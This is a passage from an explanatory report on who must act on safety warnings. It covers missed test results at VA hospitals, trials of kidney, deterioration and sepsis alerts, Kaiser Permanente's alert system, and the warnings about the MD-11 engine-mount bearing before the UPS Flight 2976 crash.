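Hospitals also investigate individual failures. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the Houston hospital, asks local teams to write a root cause analysis, an account of what happened and why, after serious incidents and near misses. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* (Powell, Sittig and colleagues, 2020) examined 88 of these reports from 2013 to 2018, all involving a delayed diagnosis and a problem with computer systems or their use. The late diagnosis was cancer in 55 of them. The median delay was six months in the 69 cases with enough information to calculate it.

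The researchers found 34 cases in which the system had sent a notification and nobody had acted on it. Of these, 20 involved too many notifications, 18 involved inadequate cover for absent staff, and 11 involved unclear responsibility, with some cases involving more than one of these problems.

Some of the cases fit the diffusion explanation well. In one, a primary care doctor and a specialist both received a patient's biopsy results, and neither took appropriate action. In another, a dermatologist said a patient needed to be seen in person, but neither the dermatologist nor the primary care doctor booked the appointment, because local practice varied and nobody knew whose job it was.

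In other cases, the only recipient was away or had left. Biopsy results went to a clinician on maternity leave, and scan results went to a trainee who had finished their placement. A second recipient would have helped, as long as that person knew they were covering. But one nominated stand-in, who received more than 200 notifications in a day, still missed an abnormal result.

These figures do not show how common each problem is across the VA. Hospitals submit the reports voluntarily, and Powell and colleagues had no cases without delays for comparison. They also warn that local teams tend to stop looking once they find a human error, which may exaggerate individuals' role.

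An overloaded clinician may resent being the second recipient of an alert. Hysong, Sawhney and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting*, held focus groups with 44 staff at two VA hospitals. One primary care clinician reported getting 60 to 70 alerts a day and spending two to three minutes on each, a total of two to three and a half hours, with no time set aside for them. Another objected to receiving a surgeon's alerts: "I don't need to be a backup for him." This clinician saw the alerts as a colleague's unfinished work, though the hospital may have intended the copies as a safeguard.

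The software also could not track a result after the recipient had dealt with the alert. Some clinicians deliberately left their notes unsigned so that the system would keep sending them reminders.

### Rules about who must act

Singh and colleagues proposed that every hospital publish a policy stating whether the person who ordered a test or the primary care clinician must follow it up. They also wanted alerts to stay on the screen until a clinician had signed a statement of what they had done. The software would then record the clinician's response as well as the opening of the alert, which is the basis of closed-loop follow-up.

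The VA has since given the ordering clinician a duty to communicate all test results to the patient by a deadline. A March 2009 directive allowed 14 days. *Alleged Delays in Notifying Patients of Biopsy Results* (2013), by the department's inspector general (VA OIG), confirmed that a hospital in Salisbury, North Carolina, had been late in telling patients their biopsy results. The later limits for abnormal results are seven days if the patient needs treatment and 14 if not (Meyer, Scott and Singh, 2022, *Adherence to national guidelines for timeliness of test results communication to patients*).

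These rules assign responsibility and set a deadline only for informing the patient. A patient who knows about a suspicious scan can ask what happens next, which is a useful safeguard but does not guarantee that anyone will arrange a biopsy.

Each clinic also has to assign someone to carry out a national rule. VA OIG's *Inspection of the VA New Mexico Healthcare System in Albuquerque* (2026) notes that the current directive dates from July 2023 and was amended in September 2024. Some hospitals were still putting it into practice in 2026. VA OIG's *All Reports* lists a recommendation that a hospital's leaders write each staff member's role in communicating results into every service's procedures, which was closed in February 2026. VA OIG lists a similar recommendation to another facility as open. A third facility had to set up a formal process for measuring its performance and reporting it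 to an oversight committee, and VA OIG marked this as complete in September 2026.

### Software that looks for missed results

Researchers have also tried using programs to search records for abnormal results with no sign of follow-up. These programs can find a neglected result whether or not anyone opened the alert, but somebody must then persuade a clinician to act.

*Communicating Findings of Delayed Diagnostic Evaluation to Primary Care Providers* (Meyer, Murphy and Singh, 2016) describes a trial at a VA hospital and a private health system. Software searched the records of about 118,400 patients for possible delays in diagnosing lung, bowel or prostate cancer, and reviewers confirmed the delays by hand. The researchers then contacted the clinicians of 369 patients and left the clinicians of 364 others to their usual practice.

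The researchers first sent a secure e-mail naming the patient and the test. Within a week, 41 of the 369 patients (11.1%) had received follow-up. The researchers then tried to telephone the clinicians or nurses of the other 328, and 225 of those patients received follow-up. If nobody answered after up to three attempts, the researchers contacted the clinic's director, which led to follow-up in 5 of 11 cases.

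By the final review, 73.4% of patients in the contacted group had received a diagnostic evaluation, compared with 52.2% in the other group. The whole sequence added about 21 percentage points, and some of the follow-up after telephone calls would have happened anyway. The calls are still more informative than those in the Houston study because the researchers did not reserve them for emergencies.

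However, the researchers contacted a director only if they could not reach the clinician or nurse. In 92 cases, somebody took the call but the patient still received no follow-up, and nobody more senior heard about it. The procedure escalated when nobody acknowledged the alert, as Google's paging system does, but not when somebody acknowledged it and didn't act.

Later trials found that prompting clinicians through their software did little by itself. *A Multilevel Primary Care Intervention to Improve Follow-Up* (Atlas, Tosteson and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 44 US primary care practices to four approaches for patients with overdue cancer-screening results. With reminders in the electronic record, 22.7% of patients completed the recommended follow-up within 120 days, compared with 22.9% under usual care. Adding a letter and a telephone call to the patient raised this to 31.0%. Further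 help with problems such as transport and housing made almost no difference (31.4%).

The improvement came from contacting the patient, who has more at stake than any clinician but cannot order the test alone. More than two-thirds of patients still had not completed follow-up by the deadline.

In *A Virtual Breakthrough Series Collaborative for Missed Test Results*, Zubkoff, Zimolzak and colleagues (2024) tested search software combined with six months of coaching at 11 VA medical centres, which adopted the programme at different times, in random order. Follow-up fell by 0.8 percentage points for results suggesting bowel cancer and rose by 0.4 points for results suggesting lung cancer, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. The confidence intervals reached between five and seven points in either direction, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. It also took place during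 the COVID-19 pandemic.

Each of the 11 centres chose its own remedies. Ten gave patients better access to their results and six tried to reduce unnecessary notifications, but none set aside time for clinicians to review results and act on them.

### Missed results in 2025 and 2026

An Australian trial published in 2025 also found no clear benefit. *Future Health Today and patients at risk of undiagnosed cancer* covers 7,555 general practice patients in Victoria and Tasmania whose blood tests suggested a risk of cancer. Some practices received software that recommended further investigation, along with training and support. *Implementation of a Quality Improvement and Clinical Decision Support Tool* reports that after a year, 76.2% of patients in these practices had received follow-up in line with guidelines, compared with 70% in the other practices. The adjusted difference was 2.6 percentage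 points, with a confidence interval from −2.8 to 7.9.

These rates can't be compared directly with Houston's much lower 7.7% because the studies measured different things. Singh and colleagues counted any response, including a call to the patient, and telephoned clinicians to ask about undocumented action. Search software usually looks for a specific next test. In 14 years of VA data, it flagged an average of 45.4% of abnormal lung scans and 55.5% of positive stool tests as lacking follow-up, according to *Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results* (2024). Many of those flags may be false positives, since reviewers in the trial by Meyer and colleagues confirmed only 749 of the 1,256 delays that the software had flagged.

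Individual hospitals report very different results. A project at the VA hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, retrained the staff who cover for absent colleagues, updated its policies and began tracking when clinicians notified patients. *Closing the Loop*, a conference abstract from the industrial engineers' institute IISE, reports that compliance with the notification rules rose from 76% to 94% by late 2024 and the number of open alerts fell from 578,000 to 158,000. The project had no comparison hospital, and the Houston study found that clearing an alert does not mean the patient has been treated.

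At the VA's Albany hospital in New York, compliance for urgent test results was 63%, 53% and 55% in three consecutive quarters, against a national average of 81%. *The Radiologists Left, and the Test Results Went With Them* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post about an inspector general's report, gives these figures and links the failures to unfilled radiology posts. If that is right, the problem was a shortage of staff, and a clearer rule about who must act would not have solved it.

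## Hospital alerts that inform and alerts that summon a responder

Every patient in the Houston study of scan results had an alert, so the study could not show how patients would have fared without one. Other hospital researchers have tested this by using software to detect a problem in every patient and hiding the warning for some of them. In some of these trials the alert only informed a clinician, and in others it required a nurse to assess the patient by a deadline.

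If a duty to act makes an alert more useful, patients should do better when an alert requires somebody to come to the bedside. Fewer patients died under one large system of this kind, run by Kaiser Permanente in California. But the system also came with extra nurses, and its researchers did not randomise patients.

### Kidney-injury alerts

Acute kidney injury is an abrupt fall in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It affects about 15% of hospital patients, causes no symptoms, and appears in the records of fewer than half of those who have it. A computer can detect it easily from routine blood tests, so many hospitals have introduced alerts.

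F. Perry Wilson, a kidney specialist, and colleagues published the first randomised trial of these alerts in 2015. They assigned 1,201 patients at the University of Pennsylvania to an alert and 1,192 to usual care. *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* describes the alert as a page to a clinician and a pharmacist with a link to treatment guidelines. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for children's kidney specialists, reports no difference in consultations with kidney specialists, prescriptions of drugs that can harm the kidneys, or length of stay. Within 14 days, 7.7% of the alert group and 7.1% of the usual-care group had died, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58).

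In a later, larger trial, *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. This time, a pop-up appeared whenever a clinician who could order treatment opened the patient's record. These clinicians had authority to act, and the pop-up linked to a set of relevant tests, but they had no duty to order any. Clicking to agree or disagree with the diagnosis hid the alert from that clinician for 48 hours. The typical patient had seven such clinicians, and the design did not make any one of them responsible.

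The clinicians noticed the pop-ups. They ordered a fluid drip within a day for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% of those under usual care, and recorded the diagnosis more often (70.0% against 63.0%). But patients did not benefit. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe injury, compared with 20.9% under usual care. The relative risk (the first rate divided by the second) was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.13.

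At the two hospitals without teaching programmes, 59 of 379 patients with alerts died within 14 days (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 under usual care (8.6%). Chance would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.003), and the usual-care rate matched the death rate at these hospitals before the trial. But Wilson and colleagues split the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing that results varied between them, and they call the finding hypothesis-generating. Deaths were slightly less common with alerts at the four teaching hospitals, so the overall death rate was 8.9% in both groups.

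They could not find a mechanism either, since neither the extra fluids nor the number of other alerts accounted for the deaths. They suggest that the pop-ups may have distracted clinicians from more important care, or that clinicians may have given unnecessary treatment because they feared legal consequences if they did nothing. If the second explanation is right, clinicians felt obliged to act even though nobody had given them that duty, and they had no patient-specific advice on what to do.

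Kidney injury also has no proven treatment, which limits what any alert could achieve. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested alerts in more than 5,000 patients taking drugs that might worsen the injury. Clinicians who received the alert stopped more of those drugs, and outcomes improved in one subgroup, according to *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022). The evidence on kidney alerts in general remains discouraging. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a 2024 meta-analysis, concluded that they probably do not reduce deaths by even 10%, and linked them to more dialysis.

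### Two trials at one hospital in St Louis

Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis, Missouri, tried sending alerts from the same prediction software to two recipients. The software used 36 pieces of information from each patient's record, such as breathing rate and blood pressure, to predict who would need to move from an ordinary ward to intensive care.

*A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration* (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2011 trial in which alerts were switched on in four randomly chosen wards and hidden in four others. The alerts went to the pager of the charge nurse, who runs the ward during a shift. The nurses had a duty to assess the patient and tell the responsible doctor, although the paper describes the intervention as "simply providing an alert". If the patient was already in serious trouble, they were to call the rapid response team, a small group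 of staff who go to patients getting worse on ordinary wards. They had to do this while running the ward, and the doctor still decided on treatment.

The alerts identified sicker patients. Those who triggered one were about five times as likely as others to go to intensive care. But among these patients, 16% went to intensive care and 10.6% died on the wards that received alerts, compared with 14% and 10.1% on the wards that did not. A simple calculation from the 2,353 patients gives a relative risk of death of 1.05 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.34). The true uncertainty is probably greater because the researchers randomised wards, not individual patients. Bailey and colleagues suspected that the alerts failed because they depended on nurses telephoning doctors and did not lead to a specific, effective treatment.

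The hospital then sent the alerts straight to the rapid response team. *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014) enrolled 571 patients as they triggered alerts, and a computer randomly chose which alerts to send. Those alerts went to the mobile phone of the team's nurse, who had to respond within 20 minutes. The nurse had no other clinical responsibilities and could call on the team's doctor.

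Results for patients were still almost the same. In the alert group, 17.8% went to intensive care and 7.3% died in hospital, compared with 18.2% and 7.7% of the patients whose alerts stayed hidden. The alert group did leave hospital sooner, after 8.4 days on average instead of 9.4.

Part of the reason may be that the two groups received similar care. Ward nurses could call the rapid response team to any patient they were worried about, and within a day of the alert they had done so for 19.9% of patients in the alert group and 16.5% of those whose alerts were hidden. The team's nurse telephoned the patient's own doctor for 28.7% of the alert group and 19.6% of the hidden-alert group, so the duty to respond led to an extra call for only about one patient in eleven. Kollef and colleagues also question their choice of intensive-care transfer as the main outcome, since early transfer may be the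 right response to an alert.

### How the Kaiser Permanente chain works

Kaiser Permanente Northern California began testing alerts for patient deterioration at two of its 21 hospitals in 2013. Dummett, Adams and colleagues (2016) report in *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* that the clinicians' main concern was what to do when they got an alert. The checklist for starting the system included deciding who was responsible for at-risk patients and who would look at the alerts. The form for recording a doctor's response went through more than 30 versions. Too little documentation could expose the doctor and the hospital to legal claims, but busy doctors might not complete a long form.

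In the pilot, risk scores appeared on screens that ward staff could see. Before extending the system to the other 19 hospitals, Kaiser removed the scores from those screens and gave the job of watching them to nurses working remotely, as Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020) describe in *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes software that estimates, every hour, each patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing unplanned intensive care within 12 hours. An estimate of 8% or more triggers an alert, and a remote nurse then reads the patient's chart. If the chart supports the warning, the remote nurse contacts the rapid response nurse at the patient's hospital, and the two review the case together.

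The rapid response nurse assesses the patient and consults the doctor. AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), an account by the US government's healthcare quality agency, adds that the nurse must complete and document both steps within three hours of the alert. The doctor may order treatment, move the patient to intensive care, or arrange palliative care, which focuses on comfort and the patient's wishes. The nurse cannot ignore the alert, but the doctor still uses professional judgement about what to do.

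Finally, the remote nurse checks the chart to confirm that the evaluation took place and keeps monitoring the patient. The St Louis trial reports did not describe this kind of closed-loop follow-up. According to AHRQ, rapid response nurses have consistently met the requirements more than 90% of the time. That figure is based on a standard phrase the nurses enter in the record, so it is evidence that they documented a response but little evidence of its quality.

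The arrangement needs a lot of staff. Kaiser set aside the equivalent of 4.2 full-time nurses per hospital for the rapid response role, enough to keep one on duty at all hours if each works 40 hours a week. The system handles about 16,000 alerts a year, or roughly two per hospital per day. The rapid response nurses also visit other high-risk patients.

### What might explain the fall in deaths at Kaiser

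Kaiser switched the system on at the 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues compared 15,487 hospital stays in which the alert reached a nurse with 28,462 in which it would have reached one if the system had been running. Some of the comparison stays took place before the first hospital started, and others at hospitals that had not yet started. Of the patients treated with the system running, 15.8% died within 30 days of the alert, compared with 20.4% of those treated without it. After adjustment for severity of illness, long-term trends and other differences, the relative risk of death was 0.84 (confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

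The table compares this result with the earlier trials. Deaths are counted within 14 days for the kidney trials, in hospital for St Louis, and within 30 days for Kaiser, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

| Alert | Recipient | Required response | Patients | Deaths with alert | Deaths without | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury, Pennsylvania | Clinician and pharmacist | None | 2,393 | 7.7% | 7.1% | Yes |
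| Kidney injury, six hospitals | Any clinician opening the record | None | 6,030 | 8.9% | 8.9% | Yes |
| Deterioration, St Louis, 2011 | Charge nurse | Assess patient, call doctor | 2,353 | 10.6% | 10.1% | Yes, by ward |
| Deterioration, St Louis, 2013 | Rapid response nurse | Respond within 20 minutes | 571 | 7.3% | 7.7% | Yes |
| Deterioration, Kaiser | Remote nurse, then rapid response nurse | Assess patient and consult doctor within three hours | 43,949 hospital stays | 15.8% | 20.4% | No |

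Only one study did not randomise, and it is the only one that found a clear reduction in deaths. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that kidney alerts also looked better in non-randomised studies, seven of ten of which found some improvement for patients, than in randomised trials, which were much less favourable. A before-and-after study at a British hospital resembles Kaiser's. In *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017), a monitoring system sent abnormal readings to the rapid response team. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263, but other changes between the two periods could have contributed.

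Kaiser's study guards against this better than a simple before-and-after comparison. If care had improved everywhere, patients who never triggered an alert should also have died less often, but their relative risk of death was 0.97, which is indistinguishable from no change. However, Escobar and colleagues found no meaningful differences in the treatments patients received or in how often staff measured their vital signs, so it is hard to tell how the alerts saved lives. The researchers could not rule out that a broader change in hospital culture was responsible.

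The St Louis results do not contradict Kaiser's. Kollef and colleagues' confidence interval for the odds of death runs from about half to nearly double, so their trial could easily have missed a 16% reduction. The larger trial with charge nurses does not rule one out either, because its confidence interval extends to a 17% reduction.

Better prediction probably does not explain the difference between the two systems. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a model scores a patient who deteriorates higher than one who does not. This was 0.88 for the St Louis software in retrospective testing and 0.82 for Kaiser's model. The two models predicted slightly different outcomes, but nothing suggests that Kaiser's was better.

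Staffing is a stronger candidate. Besides the remote nurses, Kaiser provided rapid response nurses at all hours and palliative care every day. A hospital with the same staff and no alerts might have achieved some of the same benefit. The St Louis team also had a dedicated nurse, but both groups in that trial had access to the nurse, so any benefit from simply having one would not have shown up as a difference between them.

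The effect of an alert also depends on whether the condition can be treated. A clinician who learns that a patient has kidney injury may have no effective treatment to offer, whereas sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, calls for prompt antibiotics. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found that sepsis alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death across 18 studies. Hospitals often improve other parts of their sepsis care when they introduce an alert, so the alerts may not explain all of the difference.

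The contrast therefore gives only weak evidence that a duty to respond saves lives. Giving nurses that duty did not measurably reduce deaths at St Louis, and Kaiser combined it with staff, training and checks on completion. To isolate the effect of the duty, researchers would have to send the same alert to equally well-staffed hospitals and require a response at only some of them, which none of these studies did.

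### Alert fatigue

Kaiser hid its alerts from ward staff partly to prevent alert fatigue. At an 8% threshold, many patients who trigger an alert will not deteriorate within 12 hours. The system sends these false positives first to nurses whose job is to read alerts. Busy ward staff who receive alerts directly may stop responding to them. Escobar and colleagues cite a study by Bedoya and others of an automated early warning score, in which excessive alerts frustrated clinicians, ward nurses largely ignored the score, and deaths did not fall.

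An older sepsis model from Epic, which sells hospital record systems, shows the same problem. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that in a test on 38,455 hospital stays, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. A nurse who ignored every alert from a system like that would be right about seven times out of eight, but a patient whose alert was correct might die.

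Staff responded far more often to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Staff may have responded more often because the alerts were more accurate, but Johns Hopkins also involved nurses and intensive-care doctors in the design, which may have helped.

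### Prompt confirmation of sepsis alerts

A 2022 study of TREWS at five hospitals followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. This association does not by itself show that requiring clinicians to confirm alerts promptly would save lives.

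But every patient in this comparison had an alert, and timely confirmation was not randomly assigned, so the patients whose alerts were not confirmed in time may have differed in other ways. For example, Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that an overwhelmed team might be slow to confirm alerts and to do everything else. Clinicians may also confirm sepsis sooner when the signs are obvious, and patients with confusing symptoms may do worse because they are harder to treat.

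An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose prompt confirmation has no effect on deaths, and half of the patients arrive during calm shifts and half during overloaded ones. On calm shifts, staff confirm 90% of alerts in time and 15% of patients die. On overloaded shifts, staff confirm 30% in time and 20% of patients die. The death rate is then 16.3% among patients with prompt confirmation and 19.4% among the rest. The difference between shifts alone would produce this gap of about three points, which is nearly as large as the one in the study.

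The TREWS researchers adjusted for how ill patients were and how their illness appeared, which should remove some of the bias. They could not adjust for everything that makes a team slow, and they describe their finding as an association. The comparison could also understate the benefit if clinicians respond fastest to the patients most likely to die.

### AI alerts in 2025 and 2026

A Korean study published in January 2026 has the same weakness. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested software that predicts cardiac arrest from four routine vital signs. Several of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes the software. The alerts prompted a treatment review that was "optional but not mandatory". During 2023, staff at Inha University Hospital reassessed or treated 1,409 of 2,906 high-risk patients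 within 24 hours of the alert, and the researchers compared these patients with the rest.

Cardiac arrests on the ward occurred in 1.06% of patients who got a response and 2.07% of those who did not. Patients who got a response had looked sicker at the time of the alert, which makes the result more impressive. But timing may bias the comparison. A patient whose heart stopped before anyone could respond to the alert would seem to belong in the group without a response. With about 46 arrests in total, a few such cases could change the result considerably.

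Randomised trials of sepsis alerts have mostly shown faster treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, an August 2026 review, describes a trial of a machine-learning alert with 574 patients at a Thai hospital. With the alert, the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, though the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46. In another trial, with 598 emergency patients, the alert also went to a pharmacist. Median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and the median number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks rose from 22.5 to 24.1. Adding the pharmacist may have helped, but the trial didn't test the alert and the pharmacist separately.

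An older randomised trial of a machine-learning sepsis alert in intensive care reported a much larger benefit. With the alert, 9.0% of patients died in hospital, compared with 21.3% without it, according to *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*. Many studies still measure only how accurately a model predicts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, an August 2025 review, found that only 3 of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts examined what happened when hospitals used them.

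A stronger test of the Korean approach is now planned. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) is the protocol for a trial in which groups of patients start to receive AI monitoring at different times, in random order. This would avoid sorting patients by whether staff responded. If responding remains optional, however, the trial will measure the value of the alert but won't show whether a duty to respond would add anything.

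## The engine-mount warnings before the crash of UPS Flight 2976

In US civil aviation, an airline's duty to act on a safety notice depends on what kind of notice it is and who issued it. Boeing wrote to airlines in 2008 and 2011 about a part that kept breaking in the engine mounts of the MD-11, a three-engined jet now used for cargo. Boeing had concluded that the fault would not endanger a flight, so it used a type of notice that does not require airlines to act. UPS reviewed both letters and decided it had nothing more to do. On 4 November 2025, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 tore away during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground.

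The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, has not yet issued its finding on the cause. Its case page, NTSB's *UPS Flight 2976 Crash During Takeoff* (2026), links to a preliminary report and a January 2026 update but no final report. According to Insurance Journal's *UPS Never Required Detailed Inspection of Part That Failed in Louisville Crash* (2026), the final report was expected in late 2026 or early 2027. The NTSB's laboratory has examined how the part broke, but most of the evidence about who decided what comes from a May 2026 hearing and written submissions released in July, in which organisations that may share the blame gave their own accounts.

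### Letters, bulletins and directives

Service letters rank lowest among the notices an airline receives. Manufacturers use them to pass on information and advice, which airlines are free to disregard, as Insurance Journal explains. Manufacturers use service bulletins for notable or potentially critical safety problems, according to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026). A bulletin typically recommends an inspection, repair or replacement, but it does not bind airlines by itself either.

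An airline can choose whether to act on a letter or a bulletin. To make the work compulsory, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has to issue an airworthiness directive. An airline must comply with a directive to keep its aircraft airworthy, according to FLYING's *NTSB Focuses on Maintenance Procedures on First Day of UPS Crash Hearing*.

A single report of damage can be enough for a directive. In 2021, after one operator found a crack in a bracket at the back of an engine mount, the FAA ordered inspections of the mounts on all DC-10s, the MD-11's predecessor, and on the related MD-10s. In the 1990s, a report of cracking elsewhere in the MD-11's engine mounts led the FAA to require repeated inspections. Airlines had to repair any cracks and send the agency their results, which let it see how common the problem was. The FAA issued no directive about the bearing that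 failed at Louisville until after the crash.

### What companies must report

Companies also have to send warnings to the FAA, much as newer laws require some AI companies to report serious incidents to regulators. The company that holds an aircraft's approved design, which for the MD-11 is Boeing, must report certain events. According to Aviation Week, these include significant failures of the aircraft's primary structure caused by fatigue, corrosion or inadequate strength. Airlines file service difficulty reports about defects they find in their own aircraft.

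In 2005, Boeing signed a formal agreement with the FAA on continued operational safety. Under the agreement, an internal board reviews worrying events and Boeing reports them to the agency. Boeing now sends about 4,000 such reports a year. About half count as potential safety issues, and between 50 and 100 lead to airworthiness directives.

The FAA did have the job of looking for patterns in these reports, using a process called Monitor Safety/Analyze Data that is meant to reveal trends across a fleet. But its staff could work only with what companies sent them, and they received very little about this bearing. Investigators found ten earlier failures on MD-11s, described in nine operators' reports. Boeing knew about seven of the failures and the FAA about four. Only two were known to both, and one, on a FedEx aircraft in December 2022, was known to neither.

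NTSB board member Tom Chapman said that the FAA should have received reports of all ten, according to NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps in Aircraft Safety* (2026). FAA officials testified that four reports spread over several years would have been too few to show a trend. That may be true, but Boeing and the FAA would have had nine if they had pooled what they knew. Even the reports that arrived were hard to search, because airlines used inconsistent names and codes for the same part, according to AVweb's *NTSB*, an account of the hearing's first day.

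Boeing formally reviewed only two of the failures and treated the later one as an extension of the earlier case. The agreement in force at the time allowed this. Under the current process, similar failures would produce separate cases, which could prompt the FAA to start its own review.

### Warnings about the bearing, 1980 to 2011

The MD-11's wing engines hang from structures called pylons. At the back of each pylon, two metal plates with matching holes, called lugs, hold a single spherical bearing, and a bolt through the bearing fastens the pylon to the wing. The bearing is a steel ball inside a ring called the race. A grease groove runs around the inside of the race and weakens it. If cracks along the groove split the race, its two halves can slide outwards, and the lugs then no longer carry the load evenly. Boeing and the FAA expected that if one lug broke, the other would hold.

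McDonnell Douglas, which designed both aircraft, had warned airlines about the same joint on the DC-10 in *DC-10 Service Bulletin 54-48* (1980), a revision of a 1975 notice. Seven airlines had found 11 cracked bearings, some after as little as 1,500 hours of flying. The company warned that continuing to fly with a cracked bearing could damage the structure around it, and advised airlines to fit a tougher one. In the revision, it changed the work from "optional" to "recommended", but airlines could still do it at their convenience. The job took about 130 hours of labour, not counting engine removal.

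Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator for the NTSB and the FAA, says that a 1980 McDonnell Douglas bulletin described failures of the race as a "safety of flight condition", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A part that broke on a UPS plane that crashed in Kentucky* (2026). He may have meant a different document, because Bulletin 54-48 does not contain the phrase and its remedy was a stronger ball, which suggests that the cracks were not in the race. If Guzzetti is right, McDonnell Douglas, the original manufacturer, took this failure more seriously in 1980 than Boeing did three decades later.

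Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997 and first heard of a broken MD-11 bearing race in 2002. The race had split in half and the front lug was bent, leaving a gap of 0.032 inches (0.8 mm) between the tops of the two lugs. Boeing told the operator to replace the bearing immediately and the whole rear section of the mount at the next major overhaul. Investigators found no evidence that Boeing put the case through its safety review, and the company no longer has its analysis of the case.

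Two more failures came to light in 2007. In August, FedEx told the FAA about a broken bearing race. Boeing approved the repair, but nothing shows that it knew why the bearing needed replacing. In September, a maintenance company found a broken race and a cracked lug on another operator's aircraft, which had made only 6,058 flights. Boeing again advised replacing the whole rear section.

This time Boeing's safety board reviewed the case and concluded that it was "not a safety issue". Boeing told the FAA that, according to its analysis, a crack in a lug would hardly grow, and if one lug did fail, the other would carry the load. It also said that mechanics inspected the mount visually every 30 months, alternating between general and detailed inspections, and would find any problem.

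Melanie Violette, an FAA safety adviser, testified that news of the cracked lug had not reached the safety programme, and that the decision might have been very different if it had. Her testimony is hard to reconcile with a justification that mentions crack growth, unless Boeing's engineers had modelled a hypothetical crack. Either way, the board's conclusion depended on the lugs surviving a broken bearing, and by then Boeing had seen one bent lug and one cracked lug in aircraft with broken bearings.

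Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove, and in May 2008 it sent airlines a service letter recommending the new bearing and changes to their maintenance manuals. The letter covered only the September 2007 failure and did not mention the cracked lug. Boeing wrote that existing inspections could detect a completely broken race. Within nine months, the company had received three more reports of trouble with the bearings, including one about a UPS aircraft and another that described deformed lugs.

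In a revised letter dated 7 February 2011, Boeing reported four failures on three aircraft, all of which had started at the groove, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* (January 2026). Boeing said the failures would not result in a "safety of flight condition" and again left out the damage to the lugs. Mechanics were to check whether the race was sticking out beyond the lugs, a sign that it had split. Boeing recommended replacing any unserviceable bearing with the new design, but did not prohibit airlines from installing another of the old design.

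Scott Hirsch, who directs fleet operations at Boeing's commercial aircraft division, could not explain at the hearing how his predecessors had chosen which failures to review. He said that today all the failures would go to the FAA through the safety programme.

### What UPS and its mechanics did

UPS reviewed both letters. In slides for the hearing, it said that it had adopted the maintenance manual changes after the 2008 letter and had found no need for further action after the 2011 letter. UPS stressed that Boeing had said in both letters that the problem did not threaten flight safety, and that Boeing had told it nothing more about bearing failures after 2011.

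Changing the manual did not ensure that anyone would carry out the new check. A maintenance manual describes how to do a task, while an airline's maintenance programme determines which tasks mechanics do and when. In its July submission, UPS argued that Boeing had added the improved inspection to the manual but never to the FAA-approved schedule, which would have made it mandatory. UPS could still have added the check to its own programme, but decided not to, citing Boeing's statement that the existing inspections were sufficient.

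Mechanics from a contractor, ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, did the inspections. Some told investigators they did not know about the 2011 letter, and one said he first heard of it in the interview. Chris Hentz, a vice president of the contractor, wrote in its July submission that UPS required mechanics to check the area only for corrosion, not for signs of a broken bearing. Hentz and UPS complained that Boeing's advice was contradictory because Boeing had said in the same letter that the existing inspection requirements were sufficient and that changes to the bearing inspection were warranted.

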